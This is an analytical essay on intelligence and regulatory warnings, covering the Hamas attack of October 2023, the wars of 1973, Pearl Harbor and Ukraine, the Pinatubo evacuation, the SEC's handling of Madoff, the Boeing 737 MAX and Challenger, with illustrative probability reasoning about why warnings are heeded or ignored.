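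Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought Hamas was using it to guide the build-up of its forces and did not intend to carry it out soon. Two or three junior non-commissioned officers disagreed. One of them, whom the army identifies only as V., belonged to Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. V. emailed the Gaza Division's intelligence chief and other senior intelligence officers to say that Hamas forces had practised the attack. "It is no longer a plan only on paper", V. wrote in the email, which IDA, an American defence research institute, reproduces. Southern Command became more concerned in the following months. The army also set up "red teams" to challenge accepted views, but at the end of September they largely agreed with those views and reported that Hamas's leader was not seeking escalation.

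The Jerusalem Post reports that Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, learned at about 21:00 on 6 October that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, had seen Hamas activating Israeli SIM cards in Gaza. Army investigators later counted five warning signs in the hours before the attack, including suspicious movements among Hamas's rocket forces. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officials explained each one, mostly by pointing to similar events that had not led to an attack. For example, Hamas had activated a similar number of SIM cards a year earlier, according to Shin Bet findings reported by Michigan Public (2025).

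Officials also had an explanation for much of the activity: Hamas might have been preparing to defend itself, because the press had reported that Israel was considering killing its leaders. This shared explanation makes the five signs much weaker as corroboration. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on any given night is 1 in 10,000 and that each sign is three times as likely before an attack as on an ordinary night. Five independent signs multiply the odds by 243 and raise the probability to about 2.4%. If fear of an assassination could produce all five, they count for little more than one sign, and the probability is about 0.03%.

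The officers expected a limited raid at worst. Had they been weighing the risk of 1,200 deaths, even the lower figure might have justified waking several hundred soldiers. They also worried that if they raised the alarm, Hamas might notice the preparations and realise that Israel was listening to it. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has also cited an instruction that night to avoid broad preparations for fear of a miscalculation. Halevi and Finkelman could have raised the alert, but after conferring they left the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers unchanged. Southern Command planned to increase aerial surveillance the next day. At 3:03 the Shin Bet told other agencies that the signs might indicate an attack, and it later sent a small team south. Hamas attacked at 6:29.

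The army's investigators found that officers had been rigid in their thinking on the night before the attack but not negligent. This finding needs caution because the army was judging its own commanders. According to Ynetnews, a committee under Sami Turgeman, a retired general, later reviewed 25 of the army's inquiries and marked five red, including the one on that night. The committee rejected the idea that intelligence had been lacking, and stated in its official summary that information Israel already had "could and should have led to an alert and a significant operational response" (quoted in Lappin, 2025, *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'*).

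What the politicians knew is still in dispute. JNS reported that the offices of Netanyahu and the defence minister received word of the developments during the night, but the military secretaries did not wake either man. Netanyahu wrote in a 55-page reply to the state comptroller that the security agencies had assured him that Hamas was deterred and had not passed on contrary information, according to Ynetnews's *Netanyahu denies responsibility for October 7 failures*. But Ynetnews has also reported that information about the plan reached him in 2018. Gadi Eisenkot, the army's chief of staff in 2018 and now a political rival, called the reply selective and distorted, according to The Media Line's *Netanyahu Releases 55-Page Response on October 7*. Both men have an interest in where the blame falls, so the underlying documents deserve more weight as evidence than either man's account of them.

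No independent inquiry has yet examined the whole chain from the analysts to the prime minister. Turgeman's committee did not look at dealings between the army and the government, and Israel's High Court halted the comptroller's review. In October 2026 the army closed its inquiries and honoured V., JNS reported in *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). A former inquiry officer complained in Srugim's *הבכיר הביטחוני מטיל פצצה* that a separate army panel on Jericho Wall, led by Roni Numa, another retired general, had published nothing ten months after its appointment. Karmel reported in *Knesset advances bill establishing state commission of inquiry into October 7 failures* that on 25 November 2026 the Israeli parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading for a bill to establish a state commission of inquiry. The bill needs three more readings, according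 to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026).

### Four explanations

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) separates signals, which are clues to a particular danger, from noise, which is irrelevant or contradictory information. She argued that American officials had the relevant clues in 1941 but could not pick them out from everything else they were reading. Signals look obvious afterwards because the event has shown which reports mattered. Her account fits Pearl Harbor best, because so much of the evidence pointed elsewhere, and it also suits the vague threats of 2001. It fits the German invasion of the Soviet Union badly, because Stalin received repeated, detailed warnings about the right enemy and the right border and refused to believe the people who sent them.

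Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the worst failures of attack warning come mainly from the psychology of leaders. He thought analysts find the relevant facts more often than they miss them, and that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. Stalin is the best case for this argument. The Yom Kippur War fits the point about leaders poorly, because the official estimate that reached Meir was wrong, and she mobilised the army soon after Zeira corrected it.

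Betts also argued that reorganisation cannot prevent intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous and each remedy creates new problems. The two Israeli cases support him. The Agranat Commission's 1974 report objected that only one body evaluated intelligence for the whole government, so following its advice means adding assessors. Fifty years later, the army's investigators thought that an alert would have been likely if a single authority had had the full picture, which would require bringing the information together in one place. The red teams of September 2023 also support his doubts about appointing official dissenters. But even if some failures are inevitable, any particular one may have been avoidable, and Betts's theory gives no way to tell which failures better decisions would have prevented.

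Uri Bar-Joseph puts more weight on individuals. In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005) he argues that Zeira could have switched on special listening devices in Egypt, but delayed doing so and let his superiors believe the devices were working. If so, Elazar and Dayan were reassured by the lack of warnings from devices that were switched off. Zeira has disputed this account, but the Agranat Commission found that he had failed to use additional measures "at his disposal" that might have produced important information. Aghion and Tirole's model of authority allows for such behaviour, because a subordinate may hide information that would lead his superior to take over a decision. Removing Zeira might still not have changed the assessments, because his deputy Arye Shalev had led research since 1967, and the Commission found that Shalev's evaluations never departed from the conception either.

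Bar-Joseph's explanation fits 1973 best and, on present evidence, 2023 less well. Israel National News relayed a press report that Aharon Haliva, then head of military intelligence, had refused a meeting about the SIM cards as "unnecessary". But the belief that Hamas was deterred lasted through three chiefs of staff and several heads of military intelligence, according to preliminary findings of Numa's panel in Al-Araby Al-Jadeed's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ*. They are unlikely to have all been unusually careless or secretive.

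In *Spying Blind* (2007), Amy Zegart identified 23 occasions on which the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the September 11 plot. She attributed the failures to the agencies' structure, culture and incentives, which had not changed when the threat did. Of the 340 recommendations about intelligence that she counted in outside studies from the 1990s, 268 had led to no action by the time of the attacks. Her account fits 2001 best, when an agent in Phoenix wrote the right memo but had no effect on headquarters. It explains less about Stalin, whose agents reported well but whose personal judgement was the obstacle. It also fits 2023 reasonably well. A senior Israeli officer told Ynetnews that the General Staff had defined Hamas as a "terror army" some years earlier but kept planning for a mere terrorist organisation.

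None of the four explanations gives much reason to expect that officials will act once enough reports agree. Of the leaders in these cases, Stalin had the most agreement among independent sources and did the least in response. In both Israeli cases, officials had a harmless explanation that could also explain further reports of the same kind. The clearest change of mind came on the last morning before the 1973 war, when Zeira named a day and an hour. Meir had been relying on his reassurances, so his reversal probably influenced her more than another agency's alarm would have.

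### What failures alone cannot show

These cases were chosen because the attack happened. Analysts who correctly foresee an attack may also be stubborn, and their agencies may also be badly organised, in which case neither problem explains the failures. For this reason, the political scientist Erik Dahl has compared failures with successes. The cases also omit nights when officials dismissed similar signs and were right. If Hamas had activated SIM cards on twenty earlier nights without attacking, officials who dismissed the activations every time would have been wrong only once in twenty-one nights, but an inquiry would study only that night.

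Investigators also know which reports turned out to be true. The army's investigators noted that officers received many reassuring signs on the night of 6 October as well as the five worrying ones. A list of missed warnings omits the reassuring signs, which makes the decision look easier than it was. Whom an inquiry blames also depends partly on its mandate. Turgeman's committee did not examine ministers, so it could not find fault with them.

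No one can observe what would have happened if officials had acted. Ynetnews reported that Hamas had come close to carrying out its plan at least twice before, around holidays in the spring of 2022 and 2023, and that Israeli intelligence did not notice at the time. If V. had persuaded the army to reinforce the border in April 2023, and Hamas had seen the extra troops and called off the attack, officers would probably have remembered a costly false alarm. They might then have been slower to listen to V. in October.

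## Comparisons of warnings that were heeded with warnings that were not

Historians know far more about ignored warnings than about heeded ones, because governments seldom investigate an attack that did not happen and intelligence services keep quiet about their successes to protect their sources. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) also cites McCarthy's observation that most successful warnings look like false alarms.

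This can mislead them about causes. Suppose a country's intelligence services had some warning of 50 planned attacks. Officials stopped 40 of them, and the other 10 succeeded.

| Trait (invented figures) | Among the 10 attacks that succeeded | Among the 40 that officials stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Several offices each held only part of the evidence | 10 | 40 |
| A senior official had already dismissed the source | 7 | 4 |

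The evidence was just as scattered before the 40 attacks that were stopped as before the ten that succeeded, so scattered evidence can't explain the difference. An inquiry into only the ten failures would miss this and would probably recommend merging the offices. It would also give less weight to officials' dismissal of sources, which was absent from three of the failures. Yet seven of the 11 attacks whose source an official had dismissed succeeded (64%), compared with three of the other 39 (8%). Even that gap might not show that dismissing a source causes failure, because officials may dismiss sources whose evidence is thin, and thin evidence makes any attack harder to stop.

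Accounts of Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks and the Hamas attack of 2023 describe scattered evidence beforehand. Nobody has counted how often evidence is also scattered before attacks that fail.

### Dahl's failures and successes

Dahl compared intelligence failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). He paired Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway, which the same navy fought six months later. Codebreakers in Hawaii had learned that Japan was preparing a large operation against a place it called AF. They believed AF was Midway, an American island base, but some officers in Washington doubted it. The codebreakers arranged for Midway to radio, uncoded, that its water plant had broken down, and they soon read a Japanese message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, sent three aircraft carriers to wait for the Japanese,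 and American planes sank four Japanese carriers.

Dahl made a similar comparison for terrorism. The failures he studied included al-Qaeda's 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa and the September 11 attacks. His main example of success was the foiling of a 1993 plot to bomb New York landmarks, including the United Nations headquarters. The FBI had an informant among the plotters and arrested them while they were mixing explosives.

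Dahl concluded that preventing an attack requires precise, tactical-level intelligence about that particular attack, not just a general danger, and decision-makers who are willing to listen and act. He considers better analysis and more imagination less important. At Midway, Admiral Nimitz had such intelligence and acted on it. Before Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel had the same authority but no such specific warning.

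The two naval cases also differ in other ways. Nimitz had taken over a fleet that had just suffered a disastrous surprise attack, and the country was already at war, so he had much less reason to fear overreacting. The comparison can't separate the effect of better intelligence from the effect of Pearl Harbor.

A larger set of cases helps with this problem, but only if it includes both outcomes. Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, used press reports, government statements and court records to collect 176 unsuccessful terrorist plots against Americans between 1987 and October 2010. He counted a plot as unsuccessful if the plotters never carried it out, or if they did but killed none of their targets and caused no significant destruction. Police, intelligence services or other outsiders stopped 128 of the plots, 15 failed during the attempt, the plotters called off nine, and the reason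 the other 24 failed was unclear.

Of those 128 plots, 89 were domestic. Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public helped to stop 66 of the 89, or 74%. Intercepted communications helped to stop 11, and chance encounters with police helped to stop eight. Some plots are counted in more than one category. Dahl argued from these figures that authorities usually stop a plot by learning directly what the plotters intend, rather than by connecting subtle clues.

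A shop employee's report led the FBI to investigate a plot to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In January 2006 some men took a videotape to an electronics shop to have it copied to a DVD. The employee saw men on it firing what he thought were automatic rifles. He was unsure what to do, but the next day he told his managers and called the police, who sent a copy to state security officials and then to the FBI. The FBI placed an informant among the men and later added a second to check on the first. After watching the men for 15 months, the FBI arrested them when two of them tried to buy machine guns. A court convicted five of conspiring to kill military personnel.

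The employee's tip was vague, and it became a specific warning only because the FBI investigated. The FBI could do this quietly and with modest resources, without closing the base or alarming the public. A prime minister cannot mobilise an army that way. Officials may look more receptive to warnings in police cases simply because the first useful step is so easy to take.

Dahl acknowledges that his article has the opposite weakness from studies of failure. It covers only foiled plots, so he can't tell whether tips and informants were also present before attacks that succeeded. If they were present before 74% of those too, the figure of 66 out of 89 would not be evidence of what prevents attacks.

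It is also hard to tell which foiled plots were real. In 2001 an anonymous letter led the FBI to a group of men in Lackawanna, New York, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp. Agents arrested six of them in September 2002 after intercepting a suspicious email, and President Bush presented the arrests as a success. Investigators found no firm evidence that the men intended an attack, although they had met bin Laden and later pleaded guilty to supporting terrorism. Dahl describes this as a foiled plot, but it could equally have been a false alarm about an attack that led to sound convictions for a different crime.

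Later work by Dahl and others addressed the lack of comparisons. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, sorts plots into those that succeeded, those that failed because the plotters made mistakes or changed their minds, and those that someone else foiled. According to Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, the project covers 121 jihadist plots in the United States and 314 in selected allied countries between 1993 and 2017. With data on both outcomes, researchers can test whether tips are more common before foiled plots than before successful ones.

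### What makes a warning of war persuasive

Christoph Meyer, a professor of international relations, doubted that governments had ignored as many good warnings as scholars claimed. He suspected that the literature might exaggerate the quality of warnings and underestimate how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe, according to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded*.

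In *Warning about War* (2019), Meyer, De Franco and Otto examined warnings given before the violence in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. The warnings went to the American, British and German governments, the United Nations (UN), the European Union, and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. The people who gave them included journalists and charity staff as well as diplomats and intelligence analysts.

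The book treats a warning as an attempt to persuade and concludes that a few factors affect how persuasive it is: the characteristics of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between source and recipient. An accurate warning can therefore fail because the recipient has no reason to trust the sender, or because acting on it would conflict with a policy that matters more to the recipient.

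Rwanda illustrates all three factors. In January 1994, three months before the genocide began, Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who commanded the UN force there, cabled New York about an informant inside a militia. The man said he had orders to register Tutsis in the capital, and suspected the purpose was to exterminate them. Dallaire planned to seize the militia's weapons but added that he could not rule out a trap. He had troops on the spot but needed permission from UN officials, who refused it. They had never met the informant, and governments had become wary of peacekeeping after 18 American soldiers died in a raid in Somalia the previous October. The officials were also trying to preserve a peace agreement, which a raid might have endangered.

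*Warning about War* follows several warners and several receivers through the same conflict. This is its main advantage, because it lets Meyer and colleagues ask why one government believed a warning that another dismissed. The danger was the same for all the receivers, so differences in their reactions must come from the warnings, the receivers or the relations between warners and receivers. The study does not compare wars with crises that passed, since violence occurred in all four of its conflicts.

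### The evacuation around Mount Pinatubo

By August 1990, Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines had not erupted for about 500 years. That month Sister Emma Fondevilla, a nun who worked with the indigenous Aeta people on the mountain, told the national volcano institute, PHIVOLCS, that residents had heard rumbling and seen cracks in the ground. A team visited and blamed a recent earthquake and heavy rain. The institute assured local officials that it had found no sign of an approaching eruption.

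Steam explosions followed on 2 April 1991, and Fondevilla returned the next day. This time scientists installed a seismograph, which recorded about 500 small earthquakes. The scientists could not say whether an eruption would follow, but they recommended evacuating everyone within 10 km of the summit, and about 5,000 Aetas moved to camps. Her second report brought a stronger response than her first, but the explosions had also given scientists corroborating evidence they could inspect themselves.

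The institute asked the US Geological Survey for help. Punongbayan, Newhall and colleagues describe in *Eruption Hazard Assessments and Warnings* how the joint team decided it could not promise a specific prediction, because nobody had monitored the volcano before. On 13 May it instead introduced a five-level alert scheme so that civil defence officials and military commanders could prepare a response to each level.

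| Alert level | Date set in 1991 | Official meaning | Recommended evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 May | Magma is probably rising and could eventually erupt | 10 km, as since April |
| 3 | 5 June | If unrest keeps increasing, an eruption is possible within two weeks | 10 km |
| 4 | 7 June | An eruption is possible within 24 hours | 20 km |
| 5 | 9 June | An eruption is in progress | 20 km, then 30 km on 14 June and 40 km on 15 June |

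Only the director of the institute, Raymundo Punongbayan, could set the level. He could recommend an evacuation but not order one. *People's Response to Eruption Warning*, by Tayag, Insauriga and colleagues, reports that disaster councils or local officials turned his recommendations into orders. At Clark Air Base, an American base east of the volcano, the decision was up to Major General William Studer. He ordered 14,500 people to leave on 10 June, according to Live Science's *Pinatubo Flashback, June 10, 1991*. The mayor of nearby Angeles City accused the Americans of overreacting.

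Many officials had not known that they lived near a volcano. The scientists gave them a map of areas at risk and showed them a film of eruptions elsewhere. In May the scientists told Air Force officers there was about a 3% chance that deadly flows of hot ash and gas would reach the base in the coming months. The officers considered this risk unacceptable because thousands of lives were at stake.

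Large explosions began on 12 June, and the main eruption came on 15 June. It killed between 200 and 300 people, about 180 of them when roofs collapsed under wet ash. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 people escaped certain death by leaving. USGS's *Remembering Mount Pinatubo 25 Years Ago* gives a figure of more than 5,000 lives saved. Both estimates come from institutions that issued the warnings and require a guess about how many people would have fled anyway.

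Some people would have left Pinatubo in 1991 without an official warning. Anyone within sight of the volcano could see the explosions of 12 June, three days before the worst eruption. Tayag and colleagues surveyed 234 survivors and found that 99% knew of the danger by 14 June, compared with 71% before 9 June. Of the 86% who received an evacuation order, 30% got it two or more days late. The official warning therefore gave many people a few extra days, which mattered most for those who lived high on the mountain or had no transport.

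On 9 June observers mistook something less dangerous for a flow of hot ash, and the institute raised the alert to level 5. The mistake was lucky, because their report persuaded more people to leave before the large explosions. If the volcano had gone quiet instead, residents might have remembered the report as a false alarm that ruined a harvest.

Because of the success in 1991, officials took alarm more easily the following year and were harder to reassure. When lava began to form a dome in July 1992, the institute raised the alert to level 5 again but recommended no evacuation beyond 10 km. One municipal council ordered people between 10 and 20 km away to leave, because it expected a repeat of 1991.

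### The warnings before Russia's invasion of Ukraine

American and British intelligence agencies concluded in the autumn of 2021 that Russia was planning a large invasion of Ukraine. Their governments began briefing allies in November and later published some of what they knew, which was unusual. In December American officials told reporters that Russia's plans involved up to 175,000 troops. In January the British government named a Ukrainian politician who it said was being considered by Russia to lead a puppet government. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022.

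The American and British governments acted on their own warnings by sending weapons to Ukraine and helping to prepare sanctions. France and Germany also joined the planning for sanctions but still doubted that Russia would invade. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. Ikani counts the American warning as a success, even though the war happened, because decision-makers in Washington received it in time, understood it and accepted it. By the same test, it largely failed in Paris and Berlin.

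Ikani attributes much of the disbelief to earlier American errors, especially about Iraq. In 2003 the United States and Britain went to war on the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles. France and Germany had opposed that war. A French insider quoted by Ikani described American intelligence as "not considered to be a naturally reliable source" and as open to political manipulation. The fall of Kabul in August 2021, which surprised Washington, had further damaged the reputation of American intelligence.

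This history could lead two governments to opposite conclusions from the same briefing, as Bayes' rule shows. Suppose both put the chance of an invasion at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. One thinks such a warning is ten times as likely if Russia will invade as if it won't, so its estimate rises to 71%. The other remembers Iraq and thinks the warning is only twice as likely, so its estimate rises to 33%. The second government is being rational if Iraq is a good guide to how the Americans obtained their evidence in 2021.

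America's record on Iraq and Kabul was an imperfect guide to its warnings about Ukraine. The assessments of Iraq had relied heavily on old information and unreliable informants, while anyone could see Russian troops around Ukraine in commercial satellite photographs. Kabul was also a different kind of error, because American analysts had underestimated how quickly the Afghan government would collapse. That gave allies reason to doubt American judgement in general, but not to suspect exaggeration in particular.

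Britain's agreement with the United States also provided less corroboration than it might seem. The two countries share intelligence closely and had been wrong together about Iraq in 2003, so a sceptic in Paris could reasonably treat their two warnings as little more than one. British officials remembered Iraq too, but they had seen more of the underlying evidence than French or German officials had, which may explain why they believed the warning.

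Other explanations also fit. Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said after the invasion that French intelligence had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. That was a judgement about Russia's interests, and analysts could reach it without distrusting America. Germany depended on Russian gas, so believing the warning would have meant changing policy at great expense. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, publicly complained in January that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy, and he ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. Ukraine had the most to lose from an attack, but a false alarm would also have harmed it.

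### Judging a warning before the outcome is known

Dahl's account may explain Ukraine too easily. The warning was detailed, and Washington was receptive to it but Paris and Berlin were not. But if the only evidence that officials were receptive is that they acted, the claim that receptive officials act is true by definition. A proper test would measure receptivity separately, for example from what officials said about the source before the warning arrived. France's distrust of American intelligence after 2003 is better evidence of this kind than a judgement made after February 2022, although Ikani's quotation about it comes from a later interview.

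The label "specific" has a similar problem. After an attack, readers can see which details were correct, and a correct detail looks more precise than a wrong one. The war warning of November 1941, for instance, looks vague mainly because Hawaii was not among the targets it named. Researchers could avoid this by hiding the outcome from the people who code each warning and asking them only whether it names an attacker, a place, a time and a method. They would also need to include warnings that turned out to be false, some of which will have been very specific.

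The two conditions, precise evidence and receptive officials, may not be independent either. In a talk that START reported, Dahl said that decision-makers won't accept an analysis without solid evidence. If precise evidence makes officials receptive, then officials who seem stubborn may instead have lacked good intelligence. Golda Meir's last-minute mobilisation in 1973 fits this reading.

The US Army War College's *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* criticises the belief in the American defence department that intelligence will show clearly and infallibly when a war will begin. In principle, unambiguous warning comes only in the final days, after strategic warning and then signs of military preparation. Waiting for it can use up the time needed to respond, as happened in 1973.

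Pinatubo suggests that officials can act without knowing exactly when a disaster will happen. The scientists were precise about which places were in danger but not about the timing, and they had put their alert levels in writing a month before the eruption, so nobody could later improve the wording. The evacuation could start within 10 km of the volcano and widen, so the governor did not have to choose between doing nothing and moving everyone. A military commander has less freedom to prepare in stages, because an enemy may notice and change its plans.

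## Repeated complaints to agencies that had the power to act

The director of the Philippine volcano institute could only recommend evacuations, and the UN commander in Rwanda needed permission from New York to seize weapons. If inaction mostly happens because the people who know about a problem lack the authority to act on it, a regulator that can investigate and issue orders itself should respond better, especially when it keeps receiving the same complaint. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, had these powers and 16 years to act on complaints about Bernard Madoff.

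### Bernard Madoff and the SEC

Bernard Madoff was a prominent Wall Street trader who also managed other people's money. His clients received statements showing steady gains, but he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. He confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general, H. David Kotz, told a Senate committee that the agency had received six substantive complaints about Madoff since June 1992 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009). The full report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme* (2009), notes that there were arguably eight, because Harry Markopolos submitted three versions of his complaint.

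| Date | Complaint | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | An unregistered firm was offering "100%" safe returns, all earned through Madoff | The New York office examined Madoff briefly but investigated only the firm, and closed the case once customers had their money back |
| May 2000, March 2001, October 2005 | Markopolos argued that Madoff's returns were impossible | The Boston office received the first two versions, and neither led to an inquiry; New York opened an investigation on the third and closed it in January 2008 |
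| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager doubted that Madoff was trading the options he claimed | Examiners in Washington looked into it and left many questions unresolved |
| April 2004 | Internal emails at another investment firm explained why Madoff must be misrepresenting his trades | The New York examiners who found the emails held their own examination, with the same result |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor had withdrawn over $5 million on suspicion of a massive scheme | No separate inquiry |
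| December 2006, March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" alleged that Madoff had mixed a client's money with his own and, in the second letter, that he kept two sets of records | No separate inquiry |

Markopolos worked for a Boston investment firm that had asked him to reverse-engineer Madoff's strategy. He writes in his *Timeline of Harry Markopolos' Investigation of Madoff Investment Scheme* that four hours of work proved the returns were fraudulent. His 2005 submission, "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely". One sign was that Madoff claimed to trade an unrealistic volume of options (contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price). Because Markopolos worked for a competitor, the SEC had some reason to discount his opinion, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. But the staff could have checked his arithmetic against market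 data without trusting him.

The examiners of 2004 and 2005 looked mainly for front-running, in which a trader profits by buying or selling ahead of his customers' orders. Front-running is a lesser offence than a Ponzi scheme, but it could also have explained Madoff's steady returns and secrecy. The examiners could have told the two apart with a record of his trades from an independent source, but not with another complaint about steady returns.

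The staff came close to getting one several times. In 1992 they wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who owns securities, but they accepted copies from Madoff. In the first of the two later examinations, they drafted a request to the National Association of Securities Dealers but never sent it, because they thought the data would take too long to review. In the second, an assistant director asked a financial institution about trades that Madoff said it had cleared. The institution replied that it had no record of any activity for that period, but the assistant director did not pursue the matter, and the examiners testified that they never saw the reply. The investigators who took up Markopolos's third submission learned that Madoff had held no options on a date they had asked about, but they did not pursue this either.

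Such a reply is far stronger evidence than another investor's suspicions. Suppose, using invented figures, that an examiner thinks there is a 1% chance that Madoff isn't trading at all. If he isn't, a reply of "no activity" is certain, while if he is, there might be a 1% chance of getting that reply by mistake. The reply then raises the probability that he isn't trading from 1% to about 50%. That might not justify closing a famous firm, but it would certainly justify sending another letter.

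The Washington and New York examinations were open at the same time, but neither office knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it to one of them. The offices therefore failed to combine two complaints that supported each other. The five commissioners who led the agency had no chance to do so, because the staff never recommended that they act on the allegations, according to the SEC. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the commissioners had formal authority and the staff had real authority.

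The investigation that followed Markopolos's third submission dealt mostly with whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser, which he did in 2006. His registration may have made the file easier to close, since the staff had achieved something. Investigation is level 2 on the scale of official action, above doing nothing, but these inquiries probably left the public worse off than no inquiry would have. Kotz found that Madoff told hesitant investors about the SEC's examinations, and that this reassured some of them enough to invest.

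### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The most detailed account of the official response is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

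The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a binding emergency directive on 7 November, but it mainly reminded pilots of an existing procedure. It did not mention MCAS, which most pilots had never heard of. The FAA had removed the name from a draft and later said the unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency.

On 3 December FAA staff estimated that without a software fix, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over its life of about 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA left the aircraft in service. Its administrator later testified that the agency had believed the directive was enough, according to AIAA's *FAA Administrator Dickson Testifies Before House Committee* (2019).

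The estimate of 15 crashes makes the decision look more reckless than it was, because it covered a fleet of 4,800 aircraft over 30 years. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so it was deciding whether to accept the risk for about eight months. About 400 aircraft were in service by March. If the estimated crashes were spread evenly across aircraft and years, a fleet of that size would have had roughly a 3% chance of a fatal crash in eight months.

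But the estimate also assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would respond wrongly to the fault. By December two crews had faced it in service, on the same Lion Air aircraft on successive days, and the second had crashed. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. If half of crews responded wrongly, the estimate would be 50 times as high, or more than one crash before July. Half was probably too pessimistic once pilots had the directive, but the FAA was relying heavily on a guess about how pilots would respond.

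In a later audit, the transport department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were consistent with its overall process for assessing risk, but criticised some areas (HSToday). The committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the December estimate. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the details.

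A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on Sunday 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the aircraft on Monday, and Indonesia followed later that day. On Tuesday Singapore and Australia suspended flights, followed by Britain, Germany, France and other European countries. By evening the European Union's aviation agency had suspended flights across the whole bloc. That evening the FAA announced that it saw "no basis to order grounding the aircraft". Canada grounded its fleet on Wednesday, and the United States did so a few hours later.

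The foreign groundings added no independent evidence of the fault, because they rested on the same two crashes, and the FAA complained that no other authority had given it data. On Wednesday morning Boeing called Bahrami and showed him that the two flights had moved in similar ways, and that a part from the Ethiopian wreckage was in a position consistent with MCAS being active. He then told the acting administrator that they needed to ground the fleet. Pressure from abroad may have hurried this decision, but the new evidence would also explain it, so the dates don't show that foreign regulators forced the FAA to act.

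The other regulators did make a practical difference, because American airlines operated only 74 of the 387 aircraft and most of the fleet could be grounded without the FAA's agreement. When several regulators can act independently, the most cautious of them will usually act first. If each of ten regulators has a 20% chance of grounding a suspect aircraft on thin evidence, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same is true if the aircraft is sound, so having more regulators also means more false alarms.

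The same independent regulators had the same powers in November 2018, after the first crash, but none of them grounded the aircraft. They were used to relying on the FAA's judgement of American aircraft, and the FAA's December estimate became public only a year later, through news reports such as *FAA analysis predicted many more Boeing Max 737 crashes without a fix* (Koenig, 2019). A second regulator is a safeguard only if it learns of the danger, as every regulator did in March 2019, when the second crash was in the news.

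### The launch of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven crew. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against the launch.

Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, called a meeting of engineers after he saw the forecast. In a teleconference with NASA, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson explained that cold rubber might seal too slowly. Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended not launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol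 could therefore stop the launch by sticking to its advice.

Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes in private and talked for half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson kept objecting until they realised that nobody was listening. A senior executive then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the managers recommended launching.

Several NASA officials could also have stopped the launch. Jesse Moore, who ran the shuttle programme from headquarters, and Arnold Aldrich, the manager below him, had the authority to postpone it but did not hear of the dispute. Stanley Reinartz, a manager at the NASA centre responsible for the boosters, admitted to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had decided not to tell them, although his deputy had suggested alerting Aldrich. The centre's director, William Lucas, also knew of the dispute,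 but he said that the "reporting chain" did not require him to pass the concerns on (Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*). The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Engineers normally had to show NASA that a shuttle was ready to fly, but Boisjoly and Lund both testified that on that evening Thiokol had to show that it was not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," Lund said. Brian Russell, another Thiokol manager at the time, still described this as an impossible standard in The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger lingering guilt and lessons learned*.

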